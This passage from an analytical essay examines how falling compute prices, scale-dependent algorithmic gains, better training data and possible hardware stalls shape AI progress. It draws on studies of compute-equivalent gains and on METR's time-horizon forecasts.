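People also engineered the newer solvers, finding better ways to simplify a formula before searching, decide when to restart the search, and discard deductions that were no longer useful. These techniques make the search more efficient without using any knowledge of the chip or timetable that a formula describes. The experiment shows how much progress is possible without faster machines, but it isn't evidence that learning beats hand-written methods, because none of the solvers in it learned from examples. Much the same is true of the chess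 programs in Grace's study, whose evaluations people wrote by hand.

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) compares programs that learn to play Atari video games. The best scores doubled about every 12 months when developers could use any number of frames of play, and about every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. Dorner infers that roughly half of the progress came from using more data, which in a simulated game mostly means using more compute. The other half came from larger networks, which also need more compute, as well as better algorithms, so compute probably accounts for more than half of the progress.

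### What would remain at constant prices

If compute had stayed at its 2020 price, Stockfish would still have switched to a network, because the network won on processors people already owned and the first training runs were cheap. Whether it would have switched at 1997 prices is less clear. With the price of compute halving every 2.5 years, the 50 days of processor time in the estimate above would have cost nearly 600 times as much in 1997. IBM could probably have afforded that, but hobbyists could not, and the network might have been too slow on the processors of the time. Falling prices may have made it possible to discover the network's advantage, even though that advantage no longer depends on them.

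General models that serve many tasks would also survive a freeze in computing prices, and would keep taking over new tasks as long as adapting them stayed cheaper than building a system by hand. Progress on each task would be slower. If hardware supplied half to two thirds of past gains, a third to a half would remain, assuming that people would have found the same algorithms on slower machines. That assumption is doubtful, because much of the solvers' gain needed both faster hardware and better algorithms.

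The three explanations make different predictions, most clearly for tasks that stand alone.

| Situation | Falling prices | Cost sharing | Better at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute stops getting cheaper | Tasks stop moving to general methods | Tasks keep moving as models take on more of them | Tasks keep moving as people find better learned components |
| A task has nothing in common with any other | It moves once compute is cheap enough | It stays hand-built | It moves once somebody trains a good component |
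| Engineers are much cheaper in one country | Tasks move later there | Tasks move later there | Wages make little difference |
| A modern learned method gets only the compute of 1997 | It loses | It loses on a single task | It wins |

The existing evidence does not support a single explanation. Moravec reported that in robotics, learning beat hand-tuning only on faster machines, which supports the explanation that general methods win because computing gets cheaper. Stockfish is evidence that a learned component can win at equal compute, at least on modern processors. The argument from cost sharing is strongest for language models.

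A chess version of Fichte and colleagues' experiment would test the last row directly. Somebody could run the 2020 engine on a 1999 computer, once with the formula and once with a network trained on no more compute than a chess team could afford in 1999. If the network won, Sutton's lesson would have held in chess at 1999 prices, and programmers just hadn't found the method yet. If the formula won, the network's later success did depend on cheaper compute, even though the network is small enough to run on a laptop.

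## Do better algorithms replace computation or depend on it?

Better algorithms both replace computation and depend on it. They let a developer reach the same result with less compute, but some of the most valuable ones save far more when the developer already has a lot of compute, and finding them also takes compute. In the crossover model, cheaper hardware contributed little when algorithms cut compute needs threefold a year. That conclusion is justified only if algorithms would have improved as fast without the growth in compute.

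### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure an algorithm's value by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 300 units of compute and a new one needs 100, the gain is 3. "Algorithm" here covers the design of the network, the training procedure and often the choice of training data.

Most studies have treated the gain as a single number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function f of the compute C that the old method uses:

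performance of the new method with C / f(C) = performance of the old method with C

If f(C) is 3 for every C, a student and a large company both save two thirds of their compute. If f(C) rises with C, the improvement is scale-dependent and the company saves a larger share.

A rising gain can come from a difference in how fast two methods improve. Developers track a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The part of the loss that training can remove usually shrinks in proportion to C^−α, where α is a small positive number. If the new method has a larger exponent, α′, then setting the two losses equal gives:

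f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/α′)

With α = 0.06 and α′ = 0.09, the gain grows with the cube root of compute, so it slightly more than doubles each time compute grows tenfold. On a chart of loss against compute, a scale-independent improvement shifts the line sideways, while a scale-dependent one changes its slope.

### Estimates of the pace

The older estimates didn't allow for tilting. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the image recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, used over a hundred vision models and found faster progress, with better algorithms having the same effect as doubling compute every nine months.

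Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training language models had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. People usually quote the rate as threefold a year, although a 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is closer to 2.5-fold a year. Ho's team assumed in their statistical model that all laboratories had equally good software at any one time. Parker Whitfill, who later co-wrote the study of compute and staff, argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

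Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different method. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability, then fitted:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the extra capability that comes with more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe but differ in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This estimate is very uncertain. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

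The formula also keeps k fixed. If newer algorithms gain more from extra compute than Llama did, b includes some of the benefit of bigger training runs. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and say they had too little data to test it.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, based on how quickly later models matched earlier ones with less compute. A reader objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for mediocre algorithms. The objection seems fair if the question is how fast the best algorithms improve. Ho's best guess in early 2026, with all training included, was tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold.

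### Two changes account for most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced the compute by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. That total includes the switch to Transformers from the older LSTM, a network that reads text in order and updates a memory as it goes. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

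They then included rough figures from the literature: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These brought the total to 76 and left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Training the networks at several sizes closed most of this gap. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 2.5. Both figures exclude the part of the loss that no amount of training could remove. By contrast, Transformers with and without the improvements made since 2017 gained from extra compute at nearly the same rate.

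Gundlach and colleagues found a second scale-dependent change in how developers divide compute between a bigger network and more training data. A 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a bigger network. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that network and data should grow equally. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats this as correcting the one big mistake among choices that developers otherwise got roughly right. The two rules match for small training runs, so following the wrong one did little harm until the runs became large.

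Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, the results add up as follows.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues can explain. The total they can explain is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and they suggest that better data or many small inventions may account for the difference.

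Algorithmic gains over the decade were much smaller for anyone training with little compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would give.

Measured algorithmic progress depends as much on the baseline as on the scale. Suppose a company adopts mixture-of-experts once and then only trains larger models. If the baseline is an LSTM, the company's algorithms appear to improve by about 63% every year, because the gap between the two designs widens as the models grow. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage of mixture-of-experts over an ordinary Transformer is a constant factor of 2, so a study that used the Transformer as its baseline would show no further improvement after the first year.

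### How far the extrapolation goes

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the largest LSTM had about 20 million. The figure of 352 comes from extending the measured lines across a roughly 100,000-fold range of compute.

Small errors grow over that distance. If compute rises 4.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a gain that grows by 63% a year grows about 2.2-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Over five powers of ten, that multiplies the starting gain by 54. If the exponent relating the gain to compute were a quarter smaller, the factor would be 20, and if it were a quarter larger, 145. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two big changes still make up most of the accounted-for gains when the gap between the exponents varies by 25%, so their ranking of causes is less sensitive to such errors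 than their totals are. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the overall gain at 6,930, about twice the revised figure.

The extended trend can be checked at intermediate levels of compute. For 2017 levels, Gundlach and colleagues get a 77-fold gain from replacing the LSTM, close to the 60-fold gain in Ho's 2024 study. But Jack Sanderson and colleagues estimated a gain of only 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the extended trend would give about 120-fold. The gap may therefore widen more slowly than the trend in small models implies.

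The LSTM may also be better than it looks. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and nobody has put the same effort into LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that careful tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling, but they could not afford to do this for large models.

However, two studies cited in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* found that the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute. One puts the gain at a factor of 7 for 10²² FLOP, and the other at a factor of 20 for 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates disagree badly, but because the gain grows with compute in both studies, a constant factor of 2 is probably too low for large models.

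The experiments are good evidence that Transformers benefit more than LSTMs from extra compute, but they provide only weak evidence of how much more at the scale of commercial models.

### Better data or better models?

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment that focused much more on data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. They then trained models with different pairings of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Losses measured on different training texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

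At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data were worth a factor of 12.0 and better models a factor of 3.7. The two effects mostly didn't interact, since adding a score for the model recipe to a score for the data explained 88% of the variation in results.

This doesn't contradict the 352 for Transformers. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the experiment starts after the biggest change in Gundlach and colleagues' account. The two studies do disagree about data. Gundlach and colleagues judged it to be worth at most a factor of 3, with high uncertainty, but they ran no data experiments of their own, so Patel and Han's figure is the better one at this scale.

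The better data also depended partly on compute, not just on human judgement. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Some later collections started from scrapes of the whole internet and used a trained classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. The classifier needed compute to train and run, and it did part of the filtering previously done by a simple rule that people had chosen.

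If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is far below sixfold a year, though companies also have methods they don't publish. Better models alone contributed about 24% a year, less than the 33% to 49% annual improvement in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI's studies found.

Hardware matters more in the crossover model if algorithms improve 1.9-fold a year, more slowly than in the original example. If hardware prices freeze at the start, the general route takes 5.5 years to catch up with the hand-engineered one, compared with 3.2 years with the original, faster algorithms. If hardware halves in price every two years, the general route catches up in 3.5 years. Cheaper hardware therefore saves about two years, compared with only nine months originally.

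Patel and Han warn against concluding that six years of work on models achieved little, because much of it made larger amounts of compute usable. As networks grow, the numbers inside them can explode or vanish during training, memory runs out, and connections between chips become too slow. A fix for such a problem might save nothing on a small model, so its compute-equivalent gain there would be 1. On a large model, the gain can't be measured this way, because no amount of compute would have finished the run without the fix.

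They also expect careful data selection to matter less for larger models. Poor text wastes a small network's limited capacity, but a large network can learn from a huge, messy collection. Strict filtering would leave the large network so little text that it would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper Forethought cites, found that filtering helps when compute is limited and does harm when there is enough of it.

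### Smaller training runs, larger laboratories

Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 rule the Chinchilla team corrected, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that this total includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. According to a reply there, the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

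IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports the view of Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms and that training compute is a poorer guide to the frontier than people had expected.

This appears to conflict with Gundlach and colleagues, who expect algorithmic progress to slow when compute stops growing. But their accounts stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, leaving out reinforcement learning and models that "think" at length before they answer. Also, 10²⁶ FLOP is over 7,000 times the figure they used for 2023, which is plenty of compute for a scale-dependent algorithm to show its benefits.

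Training totals can also leave out compute that a model depended on. In distillation, a company trains a large model and then uses its outputs to teach a smaller one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. A study that counts only the smaller model's training will show an enormous gain in efficiency, even though the larger model had to be trained first.

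Research compute is the biggest omission. On H100s running at a third of their peak speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 84 million chip-hours and costs around $260 million at November 2026 rental prices. Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill for the third quarter would have paid for 38 runs of that size, and R&D used most of the company's compute in the first half of the year. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

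Both accounts can therefore be right. Better algorithms reduced the compute used to train a finished model, while the company bought far more compute to find and test those algorithms. According to You's estimates, total spending on compute grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

It is harder to say how much of the faster progress comes from that extra compute. The evaluation group METR found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the previous year, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI doing research. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half if you count the R&D compute Anthropic would have added to supply its faster researchers. In the Redwood Research formula he uses, quadrupling R&D compute with the same labour multiplies software progress by 1.9, which is nearly the whole doubling.

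That calculation overstates compute's contribution. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that each new improvement takes more work than the last, so some of the fourfold growth was needed just to keep progress steady, as was some of the growth in labour. The fourfold figure also measures spending on all compute, in a year when the price of renting it rose.

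According to OpenAI figures reported in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the loss of the company's models on its own code has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. A lower loss can come from better algorithms, better data or bigger runs, and here too we can't tell from the curve alone how much each contributed.

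### Measuring every few months

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks scale dependence has little effect on the efficiency gains that companies measure. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), he asks, as Whitfill and Wu do, what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Forecasts of this extrapolate from past growth in efficiency. If much of that growth happened only because training runs got bigger, efficiency would grow more slowly once training runs stopped getting bigger.

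His example uses invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, or 3.3 times as much, so the company reports a gain of 3.3. Part of that gain comes from the larger run. If the company used only 10²⁵ FLOP with the 2026 algorithms, the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5. The usual method overstates progress at constant compute, but not by much.

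Studies that use an LSTM as the baseline overstate algorithmic progress far more. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew 63% a year, it would grow about 19-fold between 2017 and 2023, and a comparison spanning those years would count all of that growth as algorithmic progress. A company that compares this year's Transformer with last year's leaves that growth out, because both models have the advantage. Only improvements adopted since the last measurement can inflate the company's result.

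Measuring more often reduces the error further. Suppose the combined gain from a year's new algorithms grows with the cube root of compute, and compute triples every year. An annual comparison then overstates progress at constant compute by 44%. If the new algorithms arrive evenly and the company measures every quarter, the total error for the year is only 10%.

Davidson guesses that companies measure progress this way and asks them to publish the data that would show it. If he is right, the sixfold and tenfold estimates are more doubtful than the companies' internal estimates, because outsiders have to compare models of very different sizes and ages.

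His calculation takes the new algorithms as given. It doesn't reveal how many of them researchers would have found if compute had stayed flat.

### How compute changes which algorithms look good

Scale-dependent algorithms are easier to discover with more compute, because a larger gain is easier to notice. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. Even a clumsy version would then beat an LSTM by perhaps a factor of 100, so someone would soon notice. On a small budget, the gain might be a factor of 1.1, which poor settings could easily hide, and researchers would drop the idea. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past advances, which found that the largest had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

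This supports the version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate in which researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models and compute can't easily replace staff. But Gundlach and colleagues detected scale dependence with tiny networks by testing each design at several sizes and comparing the slopes, so small experiments can sometimes show which algorithm will work better at a larger scale. They can also mislead, and later researchers traced the error in the 2020 scaling rule partly to the small models it was based on.

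Falling compute prices therefore affect algorithms in two ways. For some algorithms, more compute only increases an existing advantage. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute even at a loss it could reach with 10¹⁵ FLOP, which takes an H100 roughly three seconds. If compute had been expensive, the Transformer would have been less valuable, but even a researcher with very little compute should have preferred it.

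For other methods, the ranking reverses as compute grows. Strict data filtering beats looser filtering only when compute is limited. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems needs a model that already solves some of them, because otherwise there are no successes to reward. Epoch AI suggests that this training would have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. A laboratory limited to GPT-2's compute would have been right to reject it and focus on choosing better text, and would have had no reason to suspect that the ranking changes at a larger scale.

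How well an algorithm performs depends on how much compute the training run uses, regardless of whether cheaper chips or larger budgets made that compute affordable. Cheaper chips supplied only about a quarter of the growth in training compute after 2010, so investors' willingness to pay influenced which algorithms looked good in those years more than Moore's law did.

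## What would developers do if hardware stopped getting cheaper?

Developers would probably make general methods more efficient before going back to hand-written knowledge. They did this when processors stopped getting faster in the mid-2000s, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did it when the United States barred it from buying the best chips. But computing kept getting cheaper in both cases. The closest precedent for a halt is the period from 1960 to 1990, when, by Moravec's account, AI researchers had about the same computing power every year, and many of them turned to hand-written knowledge.

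### Why hardware could stall

Until the mid-2000s, chip makers could shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. If every dimension and the voltage fall by a factor of α, each circuit uses 1/α² as much power, and α² as many circuits fit in the same area. Power per square millimetre stays the same, so the chip does more work without getting hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM.

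Dennard scaling ended because the voltage could not keep falling. According to slides by the National Research Council (2011), a transistor needs a threshold of at least 200 to 300 millivolts to be a good switch, and the supply voltage has to be at least three times the threshold. That puts the minimum supply voltage between 0.6 and 0.9 volts. Near that minimum, packing more transistors into a chip makes it hotter. The slides date the stall in performance growth to 2004.

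Transistors kept getting cheaper after that, but this depends on what factories cost. A factory for the most advanced chips now costs more than $20 billion. If the next one costs twice as much and makes twice as many transistors, the factory cost per transistor stays the same, however small the transistors are.

Power limits how much hardware companies can run more than it adds to the cost. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so running it for a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $490, while the chip itself costs around $26,000. Companies can easily afford the electricity, but they may wait years for a grid connection large enough for a new data centre.

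Some recent gains can also happen only once. Moving from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers halves their length three times and allows roughly eight times as many operations a second. At 45% a year, that equals about five and a half years of progress. Two more halvings would leave a single bit, the shortest possible format. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year excludes this gain, so a developer who counts raw operations has benefited from both.

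Specialised chips have a similar limit. The computer architect John Hennessy (2020) notes that a chip tailored to one domain is more efficient, but its designers need to know more about that domain. A designer who starts from a general processor saves a lot by removing circuits that neural networks don't need, but can do so only once. In *Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress*, omid-sar reports the computer scientist Tim Dettmers's warning that without such improvements, costs would rise rapidly for ever smaller gains.

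### Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, raised the slowdown within about a week of Sutton's essay. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), he wrote that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. Because Dennard scaling had ended, better performance also required more power. Self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for their computers, while a human brain needs 20. Brooks concluded that relying on ever more computation would make AI impractical, especially on small robots.

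He expected special-purpose chips to help, but also to tie the hardware to one kind of network. Each new problem would then need a new chip, which people would still have to design. His alternative lesson was to count everything that goes into a solution, including the human ingenuity used to design networks, data sets and chips.

The forecast about chips was too pessimistic. A doubling every twenty years is 3.5% a year, which would have made the chips of 2025 about 1.4 times as cost-effective as those of 2016. Epoch AI's figure is 37 times. Brooks was writing about computation per chip and Epoch AI counts computation per dollar, but no plausible adjustment for that difference closes the gap. Much of the improvement came from specialised designs, which proved less restrictive than Brooks feared because nearly all large models now spend most of their time on the same operation, matrix multiplication.

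Earlier predictions that Moore's law would end went wrong in the same way. *Computing beyond Moore's Law* (2015) describes how new techniques kept overcoming physical limits. It quotes a researcher who liked to predict that the law would never end because "that way, I will only be wrong once", which implies that it will end some day.

Brooks's point about total cost is stronger. In the crossover model, the general route also needs engineers, and their cost can delay or prevent its win. If compute stopped getting cheaper, that cost would matter more, because no further fall in compute prices would offset it.

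### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who used to run the AI company Cohere's research lab, thinks developers would lose less than they fear if hardware stopped getting cheaper. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether bigger is always better. In her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Dubach recounts in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker plotted two years of submissions to a public leaderboard and found that small models regularly beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters.

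But a small model can take a lot of compute to train. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP by this rule. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama has about one twenty-second as many parameters as Falcon but used about a fifth as much compute. By the same rule, it used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM. Hooker's comparisons are good evidence that parameter count is a poor guide to performance, but weaker evidence that developers can do without compute.

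Samuel Albanie's experience points the other way. In *Reflections on 2025*, he recalls spending months at Oxford on hand-crafted network designs, which a simple system beat in early 2021 by using far more pretraining compute. His hand-built designs lost to scale, whereas Hooker's examples mostly show newer recipes beating older ones. Both can be right, and in either case better algorithms would be the obvious thing to work on if hardware stopped getting cheaper.

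### Prices and budgets

If hardware stopped getting cheaper, that alone would not stop the growth of training compute, because most of that growth has come from bigger budgets. If budgets kept growing as before, training compute would still grow about 3.1-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. Conditions from 2011 to 2017 were close to this, and deep learning became the dominant approach in computer vision during those years.

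Budgets could also stop growing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors facing uncertain returns will expand in steps, checking what each step earns before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer to go from plan to product, which further slows the growth of compute. If hardware prices stopped falling and budgets stopped growing, developers could improve their systems only through better methods or better use of the chips they had.

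Prices could also rise, as rental prices did in 2026. If they rose by 28% every year, a developer with a fixed budget could afford 22% less compute each year. If budgets kept growing at their old pace, the compute a developer could afford would still grow about 2.4-fold a year. Price would give developers a reason to move a task from a general method back to a hand-engineered one only if compute got more expensive.

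### How capabilities depend on the growth of compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how slower growth in compute would affect AI capabilities. They measured capability by METR's time horizon. To calculate it, METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the task length at which it expects an AI agent to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures difficulty, and that agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

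The model starts with two relationships:

time horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

C is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, E is the compute used for experiments, and F is an unknown function. Better algorithms work like extra training compute, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. A higher λ means experiments help more, and a higher β means the difficulty of finding good ideas rises faster.

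Suppose E grows at a steady rate. If A grows too fast, A^β outpaces E^λ and progress slows. If A grows too slowly, the reverse happens and progress speeds up. It settles where the two keep pace:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Now let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when A × C rises by one percent. The growth rates of multiplied quantities add. If training compute and experimental compute grow together, then:

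growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

These are logarithmic growth rates, as in the earlier split between prices and budgets. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizon each grew at a roughly steady rate up to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so the two growth rates are nearly equal.

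They used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to check whether γ is constant. The models in each family share a training recipe but differ in compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% after they adjusted for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. However, they inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and the line flattened a little at the top. They don't consider the test decisive.

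Applied to the possible stalls, and starting from a horizon that doubles every seven months, the formula gives:

| Hardware prices | Budgets | Growth in compute per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep falling | Keep growing | 4.5-fold | 7 months |
| Stall | Keep growing | 3.1-fold | 9 months |
| Rise 28% a year | Keep growing | 2.4-fold | 12 months |
| Stall | Stall | None | No steady doubling |

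The last row shows where growth eventually settles, so progress wouldn't stop at once. With a fixed amount of experimental compute, algorithms would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If β is 1, they would improve by the same absolute amount every year. Starting from the 3.5-fold annual improvement that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, five years of frozen compute would then make algorithms about seven times as efficient, instead of more than 500 times. The time horizon would grow about 2.5-fold over those years, compared with 380-fold at the old pace.

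Their published forecast covers a milder case, in which hardware keeps improving at its past rate and OpenAI's spending follows the company's own projections, with compute growing more slowly from about 2028. Models then complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay grows to seven years, because models reach that standard later and more of the progress toward it happens in the slow period. If γ declines as compute grows, as the flattening at the top suggests, the delay even for one-week tasks at 50% reliability is seven years instead of two. If hardware also stopped getting cheaper, all of these delays would be longer.

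### The assumption that only compute matters

The result depends heavily on using an equation for algorithmic progress that omits researchers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this omission rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI without needing more chips. METR was more moderate in its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expected limits on compute to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss.

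Adding researchers makes little difference if their numbers keep growing at their past rate. When Whitfill and colleagues give labour a weight of two thirds in research and assume that staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

In the same version of the model, research labour would have to grow about 7.5-fold a year to make up fully for a halving of compute growth from 4.5-fold a year, and about 36-fold a year to make up for a complete freeze. No company can hire that fast. AI agents could conceivably multiply at that pace for a while, but they run on the same chips, so in a freeze every extra agent would take compute away from experiments.

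### Capabilities measured since the forecast

Measured capabilities have grown faster than the trend Whitfill and colleagues started from. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period but 130.8 days since 2023. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its task set includes too few hard tasks.

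An AI model with a 16-hour horizon needs about 3.4 more doublings to reach 167 hours, roughly a working month. Counting from May 2026, that would take until the summer of 2027 at the recent pace and until early 2028 at the long-run pace. Both dates come before 2029 and 2033, and before the slowdown in OpenAI's projected compute would have had much effect. We therefore can't tell from the measurements so far whether slower compute growth would delay capabilities as much as the model implies.

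METR can't follow the trend much further with its present tasks. In June 2026, it evaluated Claude Mythos 5, which solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities by testing alone. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, but probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects that take several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

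The recent pace of progress may be partly temporary. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts current growth at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. A developer can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than her total budget while it is a small share of that budget, but after that it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

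The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as those that take 30, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes, so the best models crossed the easy range in the preceding years. This would make progress since 2023 look faster than it was. It also weakens the premise that the horizon grew at a steady rate because compute did.

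Time horizons on real work are far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's scale with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Unlike much research, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. The forecast of one-month tasks therefore applies to self-contained tasks like these, and the date for real projects should be later.

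The strongest evidence against the assumption that only compute drives progress is Anthropic's recent acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress on the company's own benchmark index sped up 1.9-fold. If compute alone were responsible, its growth rate would have had to rise by the same factor, for example from 4.5-fold a year to about 17-fold. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown only about fourfold a year, and better chips can't have made up the difference.

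METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain, but it cautions that the cause is uncertain and cites no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning well. A one-time shift of compute towards reinforcement learning could also explain part of the gain. Still, the assumption looks less safe than it did in November 2025, and so does the conclusion based on it, that a halt in compute would nearly halt progress.

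### Would a stall matter if returns are shrinking?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that extra spending on compute buys a smaller and smaller lead. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The loss of each model follows a scaling law:

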